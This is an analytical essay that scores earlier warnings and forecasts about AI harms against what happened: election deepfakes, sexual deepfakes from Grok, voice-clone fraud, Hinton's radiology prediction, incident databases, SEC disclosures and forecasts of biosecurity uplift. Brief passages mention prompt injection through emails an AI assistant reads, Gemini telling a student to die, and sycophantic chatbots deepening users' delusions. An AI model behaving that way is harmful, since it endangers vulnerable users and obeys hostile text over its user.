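Some specialists had expected this. Simon, Altay and Mercier (*Misinformation reloaded*, 2023) drew on communication and psychology research to argue that generative AI would have "at best modest effects" on misinformation. But in July 2023, Axios (*How AI will turbocharge misinformation*) reported that other experts saw a rise in misinformation as nearly certain, and that by some estimates AI could soon produce 99% or more of the information on the internet.

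Simon and colleagues replied that a larger supply of misinformation would not matter much, because supply did not limit how much people consumed. Anyone who wanted false stories could already find more than they could read, for free. Yet the average internet user saw very little misinformation, and a small group of strong partisans and people with low trust in institutions consumed most of it. AI would not make other people want misinformation or give anyone more time to read it.

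Simon and colleagues made a different argument about quality. If AI makes false stories more appealing, it can also make reliable news more appealing, and people see far more reliable news. Suppose 95 of every 100 news items people see are reliable and five are misleading. If AI raises the audience for reliable news by 1%, people see 0.95 more reliable items. The audience for misleading news would have to rise by 19% to add as many. If only one item in 100 is misleading, it would have to rise by 99%. This is roughly how they arrive at their claim that AI would have to help misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it helps reliable news for misinformation to gain more audience than reliable news does.

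They pointed out that somebody still has to pay to get a personalised message in front of people, however cheap it is to write. Political advertising also persuades few people, even when campaigns tailor it to the recipient.

The argument about quality is convincing for the news people consume over a year, but less so for the danger Chesney and Citron described. Even a large number of accurate articles about tax policy wouldn't offset a fake confession released the night before a vote. Dismissing that danger requires relying on evidence that people are hard to persuade, which is strong for advertisements but weaker for a shocking recording that many people believe is real.

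Simon and colleagues also set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots might persuade people through conversation. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a substantial effect for one conversation. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to do that.

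The sceptics' forecast has held up well so far, but it was not much easier to refute than the warnings, because the sceptics gave no date and no figure for "modest". They did say that most of their evidence came from rich democracies and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 national elections were scheduled for 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and fakes that were harder to debunk, but does not report that any of them changed a result. A few days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with about 63% of the vote.

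The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a much harder test of the sceptics' view. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 such advertisements and thought it had almost certainly missed others (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

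Election deepfakes may have caused little apparent harm in 2024 because most of them reached few people. That explanation does not apply to 2026, when campaigns paid to show deepfakes to more people.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates whom deepfakes targeted most, won a Senate seat in Texas. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI advertisements, and Republicans did badly in the election. These results fit the sceptics' view but do not prove it, because parties lose elections for many reasons and the advertisements may have made the losses smaller. To measure the advertisements' effect, a campaign would have to show them in some randomly chosen places and not in others.

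In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The case weakens the argument about reach a little, since the operatives could reach the audiences of real news outlets without paying for advertisements.

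Chatbots can also misinform voters without anyone intending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises tests in which chatbots answered practical questions about voting correctly about 92 to 95% of the time, and did worse in Spanish. Eight percent of American adults, more than 20 million people, said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each asked one such question and 5% of the answers were wrong, over a million people would have got a wrong answer, though nobody knows how many of them missed their chance to vote because of it.

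### Loss of trust and harms that nobody counts

Deepfakes could damage elections without deceiving anyone, if people stop believing genuine recordings. A politician caught on tape could then say the tape is fake, a consequence Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend". Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that by September 2026 experts were worried that voters would start doubting what was real. Counts of viral fakes cannot show whether this has happened, because a voter who wrongly dismisses a real video leaves no evidence for fact-checkers to find.

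Stockwell found that some people in 2024 were unsure whether the election material they saw was real, which shows confusion but not a fall in trust over time. Simon and colleagues argue that the liar's dividend does not depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes.

Warnings about deepfakes may themselves add to the distrust. During the British election, people accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames such episodes partly on exaggerated talk about AI. Researchers could test the pessimists' claim that trust is falling by showing people a mix of real and fake clips every year and checking whether they reject a growing share of the real ones.

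Fact-checkers may also miss harms that have little to do with false beliefs. Several female British politicians found deepfake pornography of themselves in 2024, and many said it had distressed them. Stockwell warns that more cases could put women off standing for office. Databases of election deepfakes do not record women who decide not to run, or any effect on the result. Stockwell also thinks local elections may be at greater risk than national ones because fewer fact-checkers watch them.

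### Sexual images and fraud

In September 2019 Deeptrace, a deepfake detection company, reported finding 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornography made without the subject's consent. The people shown on the deepfake pornography sites it examined were all women. The 96% figure may be too high, because sites devoted to deepfake pornography are much easier to search than private messages or ordinary social media. Still, it was clear more than four years before the 2024 elections that people were mainly using the technology to make pornography without the subject's consent.

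The problem later grew much larger. Around New Year 2026, users of X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate was extrapolated from a sample, and some of the images may not have shown real people who had not consented. But even if only one in a hundred did, that would be 30,000 images.

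Chesney and Citron had also warned of this, predicting in 2018 that most victims of fake sex videos would be female. This was already true of cyberstalking and of real intimate images shared without consent, which Citron had studied for years. They also foresaw blackmail and damage to victims' careers. In April 2018, Adam Dodge and Erica Johnstone published advice for survivors of domestic violence on how abusive partners might use fake videos.

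These warnings gave almost no advance notice of the first cases. Chesney and Citron describe an online forum for fake celebrity pornography that had attracted more than 100,000 users before it closed, and a man who had made a video of a girl from his high school using about 380 photographs from her social media accounts. But the warnings came more than seven years before the Grok episode, ample time for a company to prevent its chatbot from undressing people in images.

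The attention each danger received is hard to measure. Of the eleven kinds of harm with their own headings in Chesney and Citron's paper, nine concern society, such as elections and diplomacy, and two concern individuals. Harms of both sorts made headlines around the world in January 2024. The threat to elections did so through the World Economic Forum's ranking, which was a warning, whereas sexual deepfakes did so only after fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread on X and the harm was done. In 2023 Simon and colleagues had cautioned that alarm about misinformation could overshadow nonconsensual pornography and scams. That may be their most useful prediction, though it takes up only part of one sentence near the end of their paper.

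Brundage and colleagues warned of fraud with synthetic voices in February 2018. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer said the criminals had used AI to imitate the boss's voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, who appeared to be his colleagues, were fake.

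The warning was right about the outcome and the mechanism, but nobody knows how much fraudsters have stolen using AI, or how much of that they would have stolen anyway. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, but that figure does not separate out crimes that used AI.

An election fake has to persuade thousands of people, while a scam has to persuade only one, and a sexual image can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. A political campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a fake, so AI saves it little. But hardly any teenager would pay an expert that much for a fake nude of a classmate, and many more will make one if it is free and takes ten seconds. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cheap alternatives is therefore a good reason to be calm about election fakes, but not about sexual images.

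### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

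Some doctors shared this view. In 2016 Katie Chockley and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in "The End of Radiology?" that machine learning could end radiology as a thriving specialty. Radiologists mostly expected their work to change. In December 2016 the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed in *JAMA* that radiologists leave routine image reading to computers and become "information specialists" who interpret the results and advise other doctors. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, predicted that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't.

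Hinton's ten years ended in November 2026. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, so hospitals had plenty of opportunity to replace radiologists, but American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists put the country's shortage at 29% in 2024. These figures predate the strongest current models, and employment could still fall, but Hinton's forecast was a false alarm for 2021 and even for 2026.

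Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Image analysis is a fair description of what he knew about in 2016, and AI has since matched radiologists at some narrow tasks. But his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if analysing images is nearly the whole job.

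A study published in 2013 had already found that radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI had taken over all the image reading and nothing else had changed, hospitals would still have needed about two-thirds of the radiologists' hours. In practice they needed more, because doctors kept ordering more scans.

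Hinton made roughly the opposite mistake from a pharmacist who misjudges what a medicines chatbot can do. He was well placed to judge what neural networks would learn to do, but he knew much less about radiologists' daily work.

Following his advice would have left American hospitals, which already struggle to fill their vacancies, with even fewer radiologists. A new radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school, and programmes take on more than a thousand people a year. If they had stopped in 2017, five years' worth of graduates would be missing by now. That is more than 5,000 radiologists, or about 13% of a workforce of about 37,500.

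## Published lists of AI risks compared with recorded incidents

People remember Hinton's warning because it failed and Østergaard's because cases followed, so famous warnings are a poor sample of all warnings. Researchers have published long lists of possible harms from AI, most of which never became famous. Comparing a whole list with recorded incidents should be a fairer test of foresight, because nobody has picked out the successes or the failures. But the result depends heavily on who wrote the list and who recorded the incidents.

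### What gets into the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms that people attribute to AI systems. Anyone can submit a news report. Editors review it and group all reports about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counts 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, based on 4,743 reports.

The editors include any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, whereas the OECD classifies near misses as hazards, not incidents. One of their earliest entries is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

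*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the database can contain only what someone has made public, while the companies that run AI systems can collect much fuller records. The database also depends on what a few people read. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven people had submitted more than 70% of the incidents, and that most of the systems involved came from American companies.

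Some harms are hard to count even when they are well known. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to do damage, and the harm to the families has no clear end. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, the same number as for a single deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

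The OECD runs a separate monitor that uses language models to search the news for incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the monitor probably splits some incidents into several entries, because it groups articles within a four-day window and articles about one event can appear months apart. The total is probably still too low for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported.

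### What gets into the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines published lists of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched for documents that classify the risks of AI, extracted each risk and sorted the results into seven categories and 24 narrower types. Of the 17,288 articles they found, 43 met their criteria. Another 31 documents were later added at experts' suggestion, and by March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

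The collection of published lists doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, though a separate Delphi study, which surveys experts in repeated rounds, has had them rank 24 AI risks. Most of the documents in the collection don't try to be complete, and the average document covers only eight of the 24 types of risk.

Slattery and colleagues' repository excludes non-English documents, editorials, and frameworks limited to one sector or one category of risk. Østergaard's 2023 warning would have been excluded on at least two of these grounds, as would a pharmacist's list of the dangers of chatbots that give advice on medicines. The repository therefore mostly records the concerns of people who study AI in general, and is a poor guide to what domain experts expected.

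### Comparing developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the repository and the incident database with warnings that AI developers gave in model cards, the descriptions they publish alongside their models. The model cards came from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

In July 2024, researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards and found that 64,116 had a section related to risks. About 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the template. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The language model GPT-4o extracted these mentions and reduced each to a short phrase.

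Rao and colleagues took researchers' views from the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which came from 43 frameworks, and real harms from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. Slattery's team had already sorted the researchers' risks into the seven categories by hand. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each of the developers' risks and each incident three times, and kept the categories it assigned at least twice.

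| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

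The researchers' shares in the table add up to 60%, so the two categories left blank account for at most 40% between them.

Developers wrote mainly about bias and technical failures, which they can test for themselves and which make up about half of the incidents. Researchers paid far more attention to effects on society. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have "blind spots" for malicious use and misinformation, perhaps because these depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict. Most of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

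### Do the experts have blind spots?

A risk's share of the mentions in a list is not an estimate of its probability. Suppose a household safety guide lists fifty dangers, two of which involve stairs, and falls on stairs cause a third of serious accidents. Stairs make up only 4% of the list, but the guide's author hasn't overlooked them and may even have put them first.

Copying is another problem with the developers' figures. The 37,401 mentions contain only 2,863 distinct risks, so each appears about 13 times on average. Rao and colleagues deliberately kept the duplicates because the same risk can also recur in research papers and the news. But a developer who copies a model card hasn't made a fresh judgement about what could go wrong. Many models also have little to do with the harms in the news. For example, the developer of a model that sorts customer reviews has no reason to warn about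 deepfake scams.

Still, some developers who should have warned about malicious use did so poorly. The card for one video model lists as a risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which would hardly help anyone prevent a scam. Poor warnings like this one are better evidence of a blind spot than the 4% figure.

The share of malicious use differs by only five percentage points between the researchers' risks and the recorded incidents, and the method of sorting may explain much of that gap. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' 967 risks, it put 32 (3.3%) into malicious use that human coders had put elsewhere. Rao and colleagues reasonably argue that many of these choices were defensible because the categories overlap. But the researchers' share came from the human coders, so if GPT-4o assigned incidents to malicious use just as readily, it would have raised only the incidents'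 share. In the same test, it put 26 extra risks (2.7%) into misinformation, so sorting would explain less of the seven-point gap there.

The recorded incidents also depend on what journalists report. A fake video of a politician may be in the news within hours, but few newspapers will report that a clerk's job has become duller. Different collections of incidents can also contain very different proportions of each harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases and found that malicious use made up 43% of 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Among the 1,901 incidents they could match to companies' filings with the US financial regulator, it made up only 8%, partly because many reports of scams don't name the company whose AI the criminals used. By the first figure, researchers worry far too little about malicious use, but by the second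 they worry about it twice as much as they should.

Rao and colleagues accept that slow harms rarely make news. They call researchers' heavy emphasis on socioeconomic harm forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may well be right, since overreliance and loss of agency accounted for only 2% of incidents in January 2025, and the first wave of press reports about chatbots and delusions came four months later. But Rao and colleagues treat low emphasis on a harm as a blind spot and high emphasis as foresight, so no result could have shown that researchers worried too much about anything. A concern about a slow harm should count as foresight only if it includes a date by which the harm should be visible.

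Timing also makes the matches weaker evidence of foresight. Of the 74 documents now in the repository, 93% came out after 2020, but the incident database has entries from years earlier, including one from 2017 on gender bias in Google Translate. A researcher who wrote in 2023 that AI might discriminate against women was describing something already on record. Even if the researchers' shares had matched the incidents perfectly, the researchers might only have been reading news of the same incidents.

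### A fairer test

In a fairer test, experts would list harms that nobody had yet documented and freeze the list on a known date. Each entry would state a probability and be specific enough for all five tests of a warning, which "AI-enabled fraud" is not. Generalists would answer the same questions, and both groups' forecasts would be compared with a simple base-rate rule, which assumes that each kind of incident continues at last year's rate.

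Investigators who had not seen the experts' predictions would look for cases of harm. They would need sources that don't depend on journalists, such as hospital records, insurance claims and fraud reports to banks. For slow harms, they would need to repeat surveys, for instance of how much control clerks have over their work. They would also have to record harms missing from the experts' list.

Suppose experts list 40 harms, and three years later investigators have documented 20 of them and five others. The experts anticipated 80% of the documented harms, but half of the harms they listed have not been documented. If they had listed 400 harms, they might have anticipated all 25, but a company could hardly have prepared for 400. Anyone who reports the share of documented harms that experts anticipated should therefore also report how much of the experts' list has been documented.

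### Ten risks that DeepMind researchers anticipated

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". Most of the researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind, and they finished the work in the summer of 2021. A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT.

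"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" (2022) classifies a risk as observed if there was already evidence of it in language models, even if that evidence was a demonstration rather than actual harm. For example, its evidence that language models could make disinformation cheaper included a student who had used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news. The paper also lists ten anticipated risks, which had not yet appeared but seemed likely enough to deserve attention.

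| Risk anticipated in 2022 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and cheating | Documented: criminals use AI for phishing, and students hand in chatbots' essays |
| Overreliance on chatbots that seem human | Documented: some patients' delusions grew during long conversations |
| Writing code for cyberattacks | Partly: AI-assisted attacks have risen, but attackers often rely on existing tools |
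| Manipulation of users | Partly: a chatbot shifted voters' views in an experiment |
| Users confiding private information | Partly: a Danish student gave ChatGPT 200 pages of his diary, but there is no report that anyone misused them |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Partly: Allmendinger and colleagues matched at least 68 incidents affecting employment |
| Damage to creative work | Partly: they also matched at least 50 incidents of economic or cultural devaluation |
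| Inferring private traits | Unclear: the MIT categories combine this with leaks of personal data |
| Surveillance and censorship | Unclear: the MIT categories combine surveillance with disinformation |
| Unequal access to AI's benefits | Unclear: the MIT categories combine this with concentration of power |

Two of the ten risks are well documented and five are partly documented, which is a respectable result for a list that predates ChatGPT. The incidents affecting jobs and creative work involve AI of all kinds, so language models may have caused only some of them. These counts are not a success rate, because Weidinger and colleagues gave no dates or probabilities and wrote only that they expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time. Some of the risks were also easy to foresee, since people had been using new technology for fraud and cheating long before 2022.

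The warning about overreliance was less obvious. Weidinger and colleagues thought that users might credit a chatbot with empathy or a stable identity and then trust it when they shouldn't. They added that people can respond socially to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human, which fits several of the later patients. But they didn't mention delusions in that discussion, and their suggested remedies, such as filtering out a chatbot's references to itself, would not have reduced sycophancy. One relevant case, Jaswant Singh Chail's, had already happened, though his conversations with a chatbot became public only in 2023.

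Prompt injection is not among the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2022, although Preamble had reported it to OpenAI a month before the paper came out. Deepfake videos are missing because Weidinger and colleagues deliberately covered only text. In 2021 they had warned that they would probably miss risks that become visible only with time. A company that used the list as a complete guide would have been unprepared for prompt injection through emails its AI assistant read, and for many of the scams now in the incident databases.

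### What companies told their investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must submit dated filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission that disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to check whether a company had disclosed a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred.

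The comparison started with the 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model assigned each incident to one of the 24 MIT types and identified the companies that had provided or used the AI system. It then looked for the same 24 types in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. An incident counted as disclosed if a filing mentioned its type, even if the filing described nothing like the event. Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the incident.

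| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in about 45% of cases. The figure was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 1% for what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no such risk before or afterwards.

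Companies may have anticipated some of the 950 undisclosed incidents. Alphabet's staff may have known that a change to search could ruin a small newspaper, but the law requires the company to disclose only what matters to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues interpret the pattern the same way, and argue that companies should also have to disclose harms to other people. They can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or the company withheld the cost.

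The 45% probably overstates how much companies foresaw. For 89 of 94 sampled incidents disclosed both before and after, a filing described the kind of harm that occurred, but nearly half of those descriptions were very general. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of its Bing chatbot's tendency to make things up. Tesla did much better, having disclosed the type of risk in 93% of its incidents and specifically described crashes with its Autopilot driving system switched on.

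A company can also improve its record just by listing more risks. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. After the shuffle, companies had disclosed 54% of system failures beforehand, compared with 62% in the real data. Most of their apparent success with system failures could therefore have come from which companies had incidents, when they had them and how many risks they listed. For social system harms, the shuffled figure was 29% and the real figure 1%, so chance doesn't explain that gap.

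Companies have listed many more risks since ChatGPT was released. The share disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year, so few companies were reacting to their own mistakes. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but longer lists would produce that fall even if nobody had become better at anticipating harm.

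The study also depends on news reports, because the databases do, and it covers a narrow set of companies. Five of them account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study excludes OpenAI, which had more incidents than any included company except Alphabet, because OpenAI had no such filings to compare.

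## Numerical forecasts by experts that have been scored

Lists of risks rarely include probabilities, so nobody can score them properly. In three studies since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters for probabilities on the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts.

Nobody can yet score experts' forecasts of actual harm from AI. The forecasts with known outcomes are mostly about how well AI would do on tests and how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Any estimate of the chance that AI will help someone start an epidemic depends on beliefs about both, so errors in these forecasts matter for that estimate too.

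### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

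AI progress surprised both groups, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Each group had assigned these probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
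| Score that AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably have got all four forecasts wrong, so these are hardly four separate mistakes.

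Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. They may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field. Four AI outcomes and two climate outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

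Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

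Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A forecast of no change is right about nuclear war every year until there is one, so the first rule's good score doesn't make it a good guide to rare disasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

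Hoping to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve the most trust, the institute compared people's short-term accuracy with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This is a weak test, because accuracy on 38 questions about the next three years is little evidence of how well a person judges the next eighty years.

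More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### When AI would match a team of virologists

Like the psychiatrists and teachers who warned about chatbots, the specialists in the second study knew the field where the harm would occur better than they knew AI. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for this study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

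One question was about the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists, and most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030.

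The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. It scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities. This happened within months of the survey, so the forecasters were wrong by at least five years. They seem to have misjudged both what AI could already do and how fast it would improve.

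The study also asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked for the same probability under various conditions, such as "if AI matches the top team of virologists". These are the experts' medians:

| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
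| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world where half of all untrained people could make a virus should be far more dangerous than one where AI does well on a written test, but the median expert rated it slightly less dangerous. The small difference may be noise, but the similar ratings suggest that the experts either thought a high test score signaled great practical danger or had no firm sense of what such small probabilities mean.

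The estimates themselves can't be scored until the end of 2028, and even then we will learn very little from the result. The lower estimate implies a 99.7% chance of no epidemic that year and the higher one a 98.5% chance, so a year without an epidemic would barely favour the lower estimate. It would take about 90 such years to favour it by three to one. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but investigators would first have to establish that people had caused it, which could take years.

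Another problem is that a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. This condition came true in April 2025, so the experts who gave 1.5% should arguably now give 1.5% as their unconditional forecast, unless they have changed their minds about what the test means.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

For the third study, the institute asked for forecasts of an experiment whose results were not yet out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five molecular biology tasks. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from scratch, using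 materials the team considered low-risk.

Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters switched off. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no training in the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

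Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

AI seems to have helped with smaller parts of the work. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. On the core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, or as high as 2.62.

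Over the weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. The AI models also often suggested the wrong materials, which a beginner is unlikely to notice.

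### The forecasts of the trial

Before the results came out, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compare their median forecasts for all three core tasks with what happened:

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
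|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. The experimenters were also too optimistic. To calculate the sample size, they assumed that 40.4% of participants would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it.

Four successes are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but enough to reject these forecasts. If people with AI had a 27% chance of success, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded, and four or fewer successes would almost never happen. Even with the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer would happen less than 1% of the time.

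The trial is weaker evidence about how much AI multiplies the chance of success. The forecasters' medians, 12% without AI and 27% with it, imply that AI would slightly more than double that chance, and the results are compatible with this. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The forecasters clearly expected too many people to succeed, but they may have been less wrong about AI's effect than the gap between 27% and 5.2% suggests.

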